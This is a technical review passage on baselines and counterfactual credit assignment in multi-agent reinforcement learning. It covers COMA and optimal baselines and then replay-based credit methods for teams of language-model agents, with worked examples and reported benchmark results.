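In the three-agent game, the optimal and counterfactual baselines are identical when every agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5, because both of agent 1's actions have the same squared score. They differ once agent 1 has learned to favor one action. Suppose it chooses 1 with probability 0.9 while its teammates stay at 0.5. With two actions, the optimal baseline weights each action's value by the probability of the other action, so when both teammates choose 1, it is 0.1, while the counterfactual baseline is 0.9. When either teammate chooses 0, both baselines are 0.

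| Baseline | Possible gradient estimates | Variance | Plays with a step in the wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11, 0 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Value, 0.225 | 2.25, 0.86, −0.25 | 0.65 | 67.5% |
| Counterfactual | 9, 0.11, 0 | 1.97 | 0% |
| Optimal | 1, 0 | 0.19 | 0% |

The true gradient is still 0.25. The counterfactual baseline has by far the highest variance, almost all of it from the rare plays in which agent 1 alone spoils the result and receives a push of 9. In this game the counterfactual baseline has lower variance than both the value baseline and no baseline only while agent 1 chooses 1 less than two thirds of the time. The comparison with no baseline depends on failure being worth exactly 0. Adding 10 to every reward would make the estimate without a baseline extremely noisy but would not change the gap between the counterfactual and optimal baselines.

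This qualifies the case for COMA. Foerster and colleagues pointed out that COMA's advantage shrinks as an agent's policy becomes nearly deterministic. But the score of an action the agent now rarely takes grows at the same time, and the product of the two can be large.

If the critic supplies a value for every action, there is also a way to remove this noise without any baseline. The algorithm can add up the gradient over all of agent i's actions instead of using only the one it took:

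```
Σ_a Q(s, a_-i, a) ∇π_i(a)
```

In the example with values 2, 1 and 100, this gives the same gradient, (−7.76, −1.07, 8.83), whichever action the agent takes, so the variance falls from 673 to zero. The optimal baseline is therefore useful mainly to algorithms that keep the sampled action or return. Neither method affects the noise from the teammates' actions, which accounts for all of the 0.19 in the table.

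### Tests of the optimal baseline

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* tested the output-layer version of the optimal baseline with five random seeds per method. On three easy StarCraft maps (3m, 8m and 2s3z), COMA trained more steadily and reached higher rewards with this baseline than with the counterfactual one. The paper left out harder maps, citing an earlier benchmark in which ordinary COMA did badly on them.

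The multi-agent PPO experiments compare the optimal baseline with a state-value baseline. The optimal baseline improved results on three of four harder StarCraft maps and raised the win rate on one of them from zero to 90 per cent. That increase is partly due to a weak comparison. To make the two versions match, the paper replaced PPO's usual critic with one that estimates action values and dropped generalised advantage estimation from both. Yu and colleagues' tuned version, which used generalised advantage estimation and an ordinary value baseline, won 88 to 94 per cent of battles on three of the same four maps.

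Actions in Multi-Agent MuJoCo are continuous, so the critic can't list a value for each one. The implementation draws 1,000 actions from the policy at every step and averages the critic's values for them. The optimal baseline improved PPO's returns on most of the four tasks, with the largest gain on a running robot controlled jointly by six agents.

The paper also reports how much the length of the gradient fluctuated during training. On the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, the standard deviation fell from 0.0667 to 0.0220, far more than the uncertainty. In the four robot tasks it fell by only 3 to 9 per cent, and each difference is within about one and a half standard errors. A gradient's length can be steady while its direction varies, so this is only indirect evidence about the variance in the theorem.

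### Why lower variance does not guarantee better learning

The usual reason for wanting low variance is a bound on the improvement from one gradient step. For a smooth objective, the guaranteed improvement is the squared length of the true gradient, times a factor that depends on the step size, minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Because the bound covers only one step, it doesn't account for how each policy-gradient step changes which actions the agent samples next.

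Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020, *Beyond variance reduction*) isolated this effect by comparing the baselines b* + 0.5 and b* − 0.5, which have the same variance because they are equally far from the minimum-variance baseline b*. They ran natural policy gradient on a single choice among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action less than 1 per cent of the time. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the action worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs with b* also settled on the action worth 0.7, while all runs with the ordinary value function reached the best one.

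The difference comes from the sign of the reward minus the baseline. When it is positive, the update reinforces even a mediocre action, and the agent then samples that action more often. Suppose the probabilities of the three actions have reached 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01. The minimum-variance baseline for natural policy gradient is then 0.17, so every play of the action worth 0.7 reinforces it. The value function is 0.708, so the same play makes that action less likely. The value function has about three times the variance here, but every update is still in the right direction. Chung and colleagues prove that the minimum-variance baseline can leave the agent permanently on a worse action in this problem, and that any baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads to the best action with certainty.

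The optimal baseline is below the average value when the agent's rare actions are bad, which is common late in training, and above it when a rare action is the good one. In the example with values 2, 1 and 100, the optimal baseline therefore pushes the agent away from a bad action it usually takes harder than the counterfactual baseline does. Once the agent prefers a reasonably good action, the optimal baseline also tends to reinforce that action sooner.

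Chung and colleagues also found the effect in a longer task, where they trained agents in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. They used exact action values, so critic error did not affect the results. Policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness faster and often got stuck. With the baseline set 1 below the optimum, the agent reached no goal. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more but didn't fully converge to the best route.

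*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why a value baseline keeps an agent from committing permanently to a worse action. Without a baseline, if an agent using natural policy gradient keeps sampling the same worse action, the combined probability of all its other actions shrinks exponentially, and it may never try them again. With the value baseline, the reward minus the baseline approaches zero as the action takes over, and the probability of the others shrinks no faster than 1/t after t updates. Because the sum of 1/t over all updates is infinite, the agent is certain to try something else eventually, but this can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, a policy that began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action took about 8 million updates to leave it.

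These examples have no teammates, but a test by Liu and colleagues carries over almost directly to teams. They train one policy in two equally likely environments that the policy cannot tell apart. If the environment stands for the joint action of teammates with fixed policies, the average value within each environment is the counterfactual baseline. Their exact minimum-variance baseline has the same formula as the output-layer version above.

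The agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for its three actions. Their values are 1, 0.8 and 0 in one environment and half as much in the other. In the better environment, the counterfactual baseline is 0.82, so an update after the second action makes that action less likely, and the probability of the best action rises to 0.547. The minimum-variance baseline is 0.704, so the same update makes the second action more likely, and the probability of the best action drops to 0.279. The step size in this test is large, so a single mistake can do a lot of damage.

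| Over 20,000 runs | Minimum-variance baseline | Average value in each environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance at the start | 0.0423 | 0.0472 |
| Mean probability of the best action after 1,000 updates | 0.9777 | 0.9998 |
| Runs in which the second action still led | 2.2% | 0% |

Under the same reading, one of their theorems favours the counterfactual baseline over the plain value function. Suppose one action is strictly best whatever the teammates do, but its reward depends on what they do. With the counterfactual baseline, every update after some point makes the best action more likely. With the plain value function, some updates keep making it less likely, although these updates shrink and the agent still eventually reaches the best action. The three-agent game doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because agent 1's choice makes no difference when a teammate chooses 0. The theorem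 also doesn't cover teammates who are learning.

Practical algorithms reduce the risk of early commitment by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Chung and colleagues prove that, with any bounded baseline, it also works to sample actions from a separate distribution that keeps every action's probability from falling too fast, and to reweight the updates to correct for this. Forced exploration does more harm in a team, because each agent's exploration becomes noise for the others. If all three agents in the three-agent game had to choose 0 at least a tenth of the time, the team would succeed in at most 73 per cent of training plays.

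### COMA in an independent benchmark

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) is the largest independent comparison with numerical results for COMA. It compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five random seeds each and settings tuned separately for each algorithm and family of tasks. Algorithms that learn only from new data, including COMA and both kinds of PPO, received ten times as much data as those that reuse old data, such as MADDPG.

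The table gives the best average return during training on seven of the tasks. MAA2C is an advantage actor-critic method with a centralised state-value critic, essentially the "central V" method that COMA outperformed in the original StarCraft experiment. In the foraging task, agents of different strengths must work together to collect food. In the warehouse task, robots receive a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf.

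| Task | COMA | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO | MADDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker and listener | −30.4 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −13.6 |
| Spreading over landmarks | −204.3 | −129.9 | −133.9 | −133.5 | −141.7 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 18.9 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 7.8 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 5.9 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
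| Warehouse, 4 robots | 1.2 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.5 |

Six of the 25 tasks are small repeated matrix games that hardly separate the algorithms. On the other 19, COMA's average was always below those of MAPPO and MAA2C, and it was above IPPO's only on 3s5z. COMA did better than MADDPG on six of the 19, worse on eleven and the same on two. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned the StarCraft settings on 3s5z, so COMA's one good result there may not reflect how it does on new maps. Tuning can't fully explain COMA's results, though, because it also did badly on the speaker-and-listener task, which was used to tune the settings for its own family of tasks.

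MAA2C is the most relevant comparison because, like COMA, it has a centralised critic and does not clip its updates. MAA2C, which uses a plain value baseline, beat COMA on all 19 tasks, whereas Foerster and colleagues had found the opposite on all four of their maps. However, the two algorithms differ in more than the baseline. COMA's critic must learn a value for every action given the teammates' actions, and its output replaces the return, while MAA2C's critic learns one value per state.

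Papoudakis and colleagues offer two explanations. They observed very high variance in COMA's counterfactual advantage. They also suggest that large critics over joint observations and actions need frequent rewards to learn, which would explain why COMA, MADDPG and two value-based methods learned almost nothing in the warehouse tasks. The learned critic is a likely source of COMA's high variance, because such variance would be surprising with an exact critic early in training, when agents still act fairly randomly.

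This fits Castellini and colleagues' argument that the critic has little data on rarely taken actions. Suppose an agent takes an action once in a hundred plays and the critic overrates it by 10. The error raises the baseline by only 0.1, so it hardly matters in the other 99 plays. When the agent takes the action, the action's estimated advantage is too high by 9.9, and the score is at its largest. The result is a rare, large update, which would show up as high variance. The benchmark didn't measure critic errors by action, so this remains a hypothesis. A value baseline avoids the problem because it needs no values for untaken actions.

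### Critics that add up one term per agent

One way to repair COMA is to make the critic easier to learn. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) do this in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*, which introduces an algorithm called DOP. Its critic is a weighted sum of one term for each agent:

```
Q(s, a) = k_1(s) Q_1(s, a_1) + ... + k_N(s) Q_N(s, a_N) + c(s)
```

If agent i's action changes while the others' stay fixed, only one term changes. Agent i's counterfactual advantage is therefore k_i times the difference between Q_i for the action it took and the average of Q_i over its policy. This advantage doesn't depend on the teammates' sampled actions, so it avoids the noise from them that COMA's baseline doesn't remove.

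A critic that sums one term per agent can't represent the three-agent game, where the reward depends on all three choices together. When every agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5, the best fit predicts 0.5 for three 1s and −0.25 for three 0s, but the true rewards are 1 and 0. Agent 1's advantage is still +0.125 for choosing 1 and −0.125 for choosing 0, and its gradient estimate is exactly 0.25 in every play. The gradient depends only on each action's average effect, which the critic gets right.

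This works only if the critic fits plays from the current policies. To use data more efficiently, DOP also trains its critic on stored plays, which reflect what the teammates used to do. If the teammates have since improved and the critic still fits the old plays, agent 1's estimate has the same bias as with a stale decentralised critic of action values. Wang, Han and colleagues report that DOP outperformed both value-based and policy-gradient methods on StarCraft battles and simple navigation tasks.

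### Baselines over groups of agents

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, change the baseline instead. They argue that COMA's comparison is too narrow when several agents must act together. In their example, robot A helps B and C carry a fridge while also carrying a backpack alone, and robot D does nothing. Changing only A's action gives little information about what the group of three achieved.

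The MACA method averages the critic's values over the actions of a group that includes agent i, and holds the other agents' actions fixed. This gives COMA's baseline when the group is only agent i, and the ordinary value function when it is all the agents. MACA mixes these two with a third baseline, whose group is the agents most connected to agent i in the current state. It finds these agents from the attention weights of its critic, a transformer that learns how relevant each agent's observations are to another's. The three mixing weights add up to one and change with the state.

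Every one of these baselines averages over agent i's own action, so none of them adds bias. For the same reason, none of them changes the credit that agent i receives on average. A group baseline can only change the noise and the direction of individual updates. In the three-agent game with every agent at 0.5, larger groups make the noise worse:

| Baseline for agent 1 | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1 alone (COMA) | 0.1875 |
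| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.3125 |
| All three agents (value) | 0.375 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 0.25 |

A mixture can still help in other conditions. With agent 1 at 0.9 in the earlier calculation, COMA's baseline was noisier than the value baseline, and averaging the two would have given a baseline closer to the optimum than COMA's. Zhao and Xie defend their baselines with Chung and colleagues' argument that an average value usually lies above the minimum-variance baseline, and that a baseline this high discourages early commitment.

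MACA outperformed earlier methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and on SMACv2, its more random successor, with larger leads on harder tasks. Performance fell when Zhao and Xie removed any one of the three baselines. These removal tests are better evidence for the mixture of baselines than the comparison with other algorithms, because MACA's transformer critic could account for part of its lead. The removal tests don't show whether the mixture helps by reducing noise, by delaying commitment or by making the advantages less sensitive to errors in the critic.

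## Counterfactual comparison without a learned critic in language-model teams

COMA relies on a critic because most environments cannot replay an earlier moment, but teams of language models often can. For example, one agent may write a plan, a second may solve the problem from the plan, and a third may check the solution. Each agent reads only a prompt assembled from the task and the earlier messages, so restoring that text up to some message puts the next agent in the same situation again. That agent can write a different message, and the team can then finish the task. The grader returns a real reward for the result, so there is no need for a critic, which could become outdated.

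According to *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), this comparison is exact if what follows a new message depends only on that message and the text record. Teams meet this condition if every prompt consists only of the task, fixed templates and recorded messages. Otherwise, the record must also include tool outputs, the contents of any memory and the choice of who speaks next. Random components can be redrawn, which adds noise but no bias. If something unrecorded affects the outcome, such as a database that an agent has changed, the comparison is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

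### C3, step by step

Chen and colleagues call their method C3. For one message in a run, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the current policies, let the team complete the task and record every message.
2. Restore the record to the point just before the chosen message.
3. Sample n alternative messages from the same agent, all in response to the same prompt.
4. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the task c times under the frozen policies.
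5. Average the c rewards to estimate the value of that alternative.
6. Subtract the average value of the other n − 1 alternatives.

The result is the message's credit, and it takes the place of the advantage in PPO. Suppose an agent samples three plans for a problem, and the team finishes the task four times from each. These returns are invented:

| Plan | Rewards | Average | Average of the other plans | Credit |
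| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | +0.375 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The update makes plan A more likely and plan B less likely. Each plan's baseline leaves out the plan's own rewards, so it adds no bias.

C3 fixes only the messages that come before the one being evaluated, whereas COMA fixes all the teammates' actions. In a chain, later agents read the message and respond to it, so their responses are part of its effect. C3 also measures both terms of the credit with real rewards instead of a critic's estimates.

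Noise remains a problem. If σ² is the variance of the reward once the message is fixed, the variance of one credit estimate, given the sampled alternatives, is

```
σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))
```

With three plans, four runs each and a team that succeeds half the time, the variance of a plan's credit is 0.25 × 3/8 = 0.094, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Plan A's credit of 0.375 is therefore only about 1.2 standard deviations from zero.

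### How C3 performed

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic that scores individual messages. The agent team consisted of a Reasoner that plans and an Actor that solves, both using the small open model Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the critic on 400 decision points and tested it on 100 others, with 16 fresh runs per alternative message as the reference. The critic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the reference, compared with 0.69 for C3 using four runs per alternative. A second set of 16 runs reached 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score that the noisy reference allows. Quadrupling the critic's training data did not close the gap.

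The policies were frozen throughout this test, so the critic was not stale. Its errors came from the difficulty of predicting the value of a whole message. The critic was a small pretrained encoder, and a larger one might have done better. It did have the advantage of scoring messages without new runs.

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with three methods of assigning credit. MAPPO used a centralised value critic. MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO, gave every message in a run the same credit, based on how the run compared with others on the same problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, under two limits on message length.

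| Method | 512 tokens, mean of five training runs | 2,048 tokens, one training run | Training tokens at the longer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained team | not reported in the main comparison | 88.5% | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120 million |

With the 512-token limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on MATH500 (95 per cent interval 7.5 to 9.1), but its leads on the three other benchmarks were not statistically significant. With the longer limit, its lead on MATH500 shrank to about half a point. An untrained team with the longer limit did better than any team trained under the short one, so much of C3's large gain may have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. The MAGRPO figure for the longer limit is from before its training diverged and its accuracy fell to 1.9 per cent. C3 and MAPPO also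 differed in more than the source of the credit, because MAPPO's advantages were standardised and divided by message length, and C3's were not.

C3 used fewer tokens because it reused each plan for several solutions. For each problem, it sampled two plans and four solutions per plan, ten messages in total. The four solutions served both as continuations of their plan and as alternatives to one another. The other methods ran the team eight times from the start and generated 16 messages.

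Longer chains made credit much harder to measure. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each alternative into two halves and compared how the halves ranked the alternatives. For the opening message, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The measured noise stayed within 10 per cent of the formula in every case, and the formula does not depend on the number of agents. The correlation fell because the true differences between opening messages shrank, with their variance dropping from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, each alternative would need about 65 runs before the variance of its average reward fell to that of the true differences.

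### The team's reward without one agent

Comparing the team's reward with and without an agent takes less computation than sampling alternatives to the agent's message. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's solo reward. This is a difference reward in which the default action is to send no message.

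Li and colleagues prove that using the solo reward as a baseline adds no bias if the reward does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in the current run. It lowers the variance if the solo reward is closer to the score-weighted optimal baseline than zero is, in mean squared distance with the same score weights.

A single solo run often fails the variance condition. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the size of the score is unrelated to the reward. The optimal baseline for a question is then the team's success rate on it, p. If the Solver succeeds alone with probability q, the expected squared credit is

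```
without a baseline:            p
with one solo run subtracted:  p + q(1 − 2p)
```

Subtracting the reward from one solo run by the Solver reduces the noise only on questions that the team gets right more than half the time. If the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the Solver alone 60 per cent, the subtraction lowers the expected squared reward from 0.80 to 0.44. If the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, the expected square rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Subtracting the average of many solo runs instead would bring these results down to 0.20 and 0.22.

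The full method raises a further difficulty. For each question, Li and colleagues run the team several times, run the Solver alone equally often, and subtract the question's average credit from each credit. Leaving aside their rescaling steps, the credit for run j becomes

```
(team reward_j − average team reward) − (solo reward_j − average solo reward)
```

The first bracket is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The second does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in run j, so it averages zero and only adds noise. When rewards are 0 or 1, the squashing function that CCPO applies to the credit changes the size of the expected update for each question but not its direction. Any gain from CCPO may therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps the Solver's training signal, which blends the team's reward with the solo reward.

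The measured gains were small. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models:

| Base model | Shared reward | CCPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Each figure comes from one training run, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. On AMC23, a smaller competition set, CCPO raised Qwen3-4B from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5 to 45.0. When Li and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with a different optimiser, GSPO, the shared reward scored 87.0 per cent on MATH500 and CCPO scored 84.4. CCPO also used more graded runs than the shared-reward version.

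The independence condition holds for the Thinker because the Solver's solo answer is a fresh sample that never used the Thinker's text, but the condition is easy to break in a longer chain. Suppose a Summariser restates the Thinker's plan and the Solver reads both. If we delete the plan but keep the recorded summary, the Solver still gets the same information. The reward is then about the same with or without the Thinker, so the credit is about zero whether the plan was good or bad, and the Thinker learns nothing. To avoid this, the Summariser has to write a new summary without the plan.

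Chen and colleagues also object that deleting an agent's message gives the later agents a prompt they would rarely see. In a three-agent team, they subtracted the reward with an empty plan from the average reward with the Reasoner's sampled plans. Among the 52 questions where the plan mattered most, the middle half of these differences ran from −0.08 to +0.19. They call this difference a bias that more runs cannot remove. It does bias the credit as a measure of how good a message was, but it shifts the credit of every alternative message at the same decision point by the same amount, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as any other baseline would.

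### Which teammates' outputs a baseline may use

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a general rule for what a baseline B for agent i may contain:

```
E[ B | earlier text, agent i's output ] = E[ B | earlier text ]
```

The expected value of the baseline B must not depend on what agent i writes. B can therefore use anything written before agent i acted, as well as the outputs of agents that work in parallel and cannot see agent i's output. It cannot use the recorded output of a later agent that read agent i's message. For example, if three solvers work separately and an editor merges their answers, the baseline for one solver can use the other two answers but not the edited text.

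Ben-Gal and Tong also compare two ways of handling the agents whose outputs the baseline leaves out. One is to average over what those agents would have written under their current policies, which makes agent i's contribution a valid training signal whichever teammates' outputs the baseline keeps. The other is to delete those agents and run a smaller team. The contribution is then guaranteed to be a valid signal only when the comparison is between the full team and the team without agent i. For example, if we measure agent i's value with all its teammates deleted, agent i learns to work well alone.

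Conditioning on more of the parallel outputs never raises the minimum variance a baseline can achieve, but estimating such a baseline adds noise. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with three Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each agent proposed an answer, a learned router picked one, and only that answer was graded. To estimate the reward without agent i, the algorithm predicted whether the ungraded answers were correct, then adjusted the prediction using the grade divided by the router's probability of picking the graded answer. The table shows the mean squared update divided by its value under the shared reward, so values below 1 mean less noise.

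| Signal | Early in training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact contribution, with every answer graded | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Estimate without the division in the baseline | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The estimate got worse because the router became confident, which made some of the probabilities in the estimate's denominator very small. Dropping that division from the baseline keeps the expected gradient correct and makes the signal less noisy than the shared reward. With GRPO's usual standardisation, however, this version was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward.

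In training, three agents gained nothing from the less noisy signal. Over seven seeds, accuracy rose by 3.3 points with that signal, 4.6 with the shared reward and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. Nine agents did benefit. Ben-Gal and Tong used a router that picks at random, so that no probability is small, and predicted whether an answer was correct from how many of the other answers to the same problem agreed with it. Agents trained on the estimated contribution beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, four of ten agents trained on the shared reward lost more than five points of accuracy, while none trained on the estimated contribution did.

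Rewarding the agent whose answer the router picked did almost as well as using the estimated contribution, which did better in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.07). Rewarding the picked agent is unbiased only because the router was random. With a router that judges the answers, an agent also earns reward by displacing a teammate whose answer was equally good. The nine agents never read each other's work, so the experiment does not test credit assignment between agents that respond to one another.

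### Checking a critic's credit by replay

None of these teams was trained with a critic like COMA's, but a wildfire simulator allows a direct check of one. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces FLARE, in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire on a grid. The simulator can return to any moment, restore the state of its random number generator, and run again with a different action.

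Moghaddasi trained teams with MAPPO and changed the reward. For the difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without the agent's firefighting action, and the agent was rewarded for the burning that its action had prevented. The score is the average burning time across the map, so lower is better. The difference reward gave 20.9 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for the shared reward, and did better in all eight pairs of runs. A simple reward for working next to the fire gave 24.7 per cent. Replacing the advantage with the credit from a COMA-style critic gave 27.0 per cent.

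The winning version still used a learned value baseline and generalised advantage estimation, so replay improved the reward without removing the critic. It also credited an agent only with the burning it prevented in that same step. An agent whose fireline stopped the fire ten steps later got no credit for that, so the signal is a biased estimate of the team's gradient. The agents still learned more from this signal than from the unbiased shared reward.

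Moghaddasi then replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode and compared the results with the credit the critics assigned. The four critics he tested predicted the team's return well, explaining 91 to 95 per cent of its variation. But their credit for individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large when he used more replays to get a less noisy reference. PPO rescales advantages, so a uniform exaggeration would do little harm. The more serious problem is that each critic ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics. The check was limited because even 256 replays per action were too few to establish the true order of the actions. In addition, half of the policies trained on the critics' credit had stopped changing because their action scores had run past a cap, though retraining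 without the cap also failed to beat the shared reward.

### What running the alternatives costs

Replay requires little extra generation in a two-agent team because the runs share so much text, but the amount grows quickly with the length of the chain. In a ten-agent chain with four alternatives per message and four runs for each, C3 would generate about 760 messages per problem, compared with 80 for eight ordinary runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this growth as the method's main limitation. A fixed budget can leave too few alternatives at each decision point. Eight alternatives shared among five decision points average fewer than two each, and a point with only one allows no comparison.

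Fitting a simple model to the rewards already collected can reduce the number of runs needed. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) models the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent and refits the model on every batch. The current policies then generate alternative endings, which the model scores instead of the real grader. On Python coding problems, COSAC reduced training regret, the reward lost during training, by 61 per cent compared with a GRPO version that shares credit. This method brings back a learned predictor with the same limitation as DOP's critic, although Deshmukh and colleagues also tried adding terms for pairs of agents.

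Each replay is more informative when the real and alternative runs use the same random numbers. In FLARE, giving the two versions of a step independent random draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, which requires tools whose outputs are deterministic or cached.

Restoring the text does not exactly restore the model's internal state either, because language-model software rounds its calculations slightly differently depending on which requests it processes together. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on credit estimates for single tokens. When the software read the text afresh, 34 per cent of the estimates that were not all zero changed sign, or moved to or from zero, compared with 15 per cent when it resumed from the saved internal state a second time. The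 changes averaged nearly zero, and making the rounding independent of the batch removed them entirely. For C3, which averages over whole messages and several runs, this is a smaller concern than sampling noise.

Counterfactual comparison is much harder when agents act on the outside world. Many of their actions are unsafe to repeat, as *Belayer* (2026) points out, because running a command twice can duplicate its effects. *Belayer* restores both the files and the running programs inside a sandbox to an earlier checkpoint and lets the agent generate new actions from there. Replaying the old log cannot replace this reset, because the new run may diverge from it. When *The Replay Gap* (2026) swapped the model early in an agent's run, 92 to 97 per cent of the later logged steps described situations that the new run never reached. If a real reset is impossible, a language model can predict how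 the run would have continued, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) advises treating credit estimated this way as a proxy unless someone has checked it against restored runs.

Even with exact replay, credit goes out of date as the team trains. C3 computes its rewards using the policies frozen at the start of each round, but by the second gradient step the later agents no longer follow those policies. Chen and colleagues limit the resulting error by using each batch for a single pass, about five gradient steps in the two-agent setting. Deshmukh and colleagues update the agents in the order in which they act, so the measured effect of an agent's message on later agents is still correct when that agent updates. Once the later agents update too, the credit that the first agent learned from is out of date. This lag lasts only one round because credit is measured afresh on the new team in the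 next batch, whereas a critic carries its errors into the next round.
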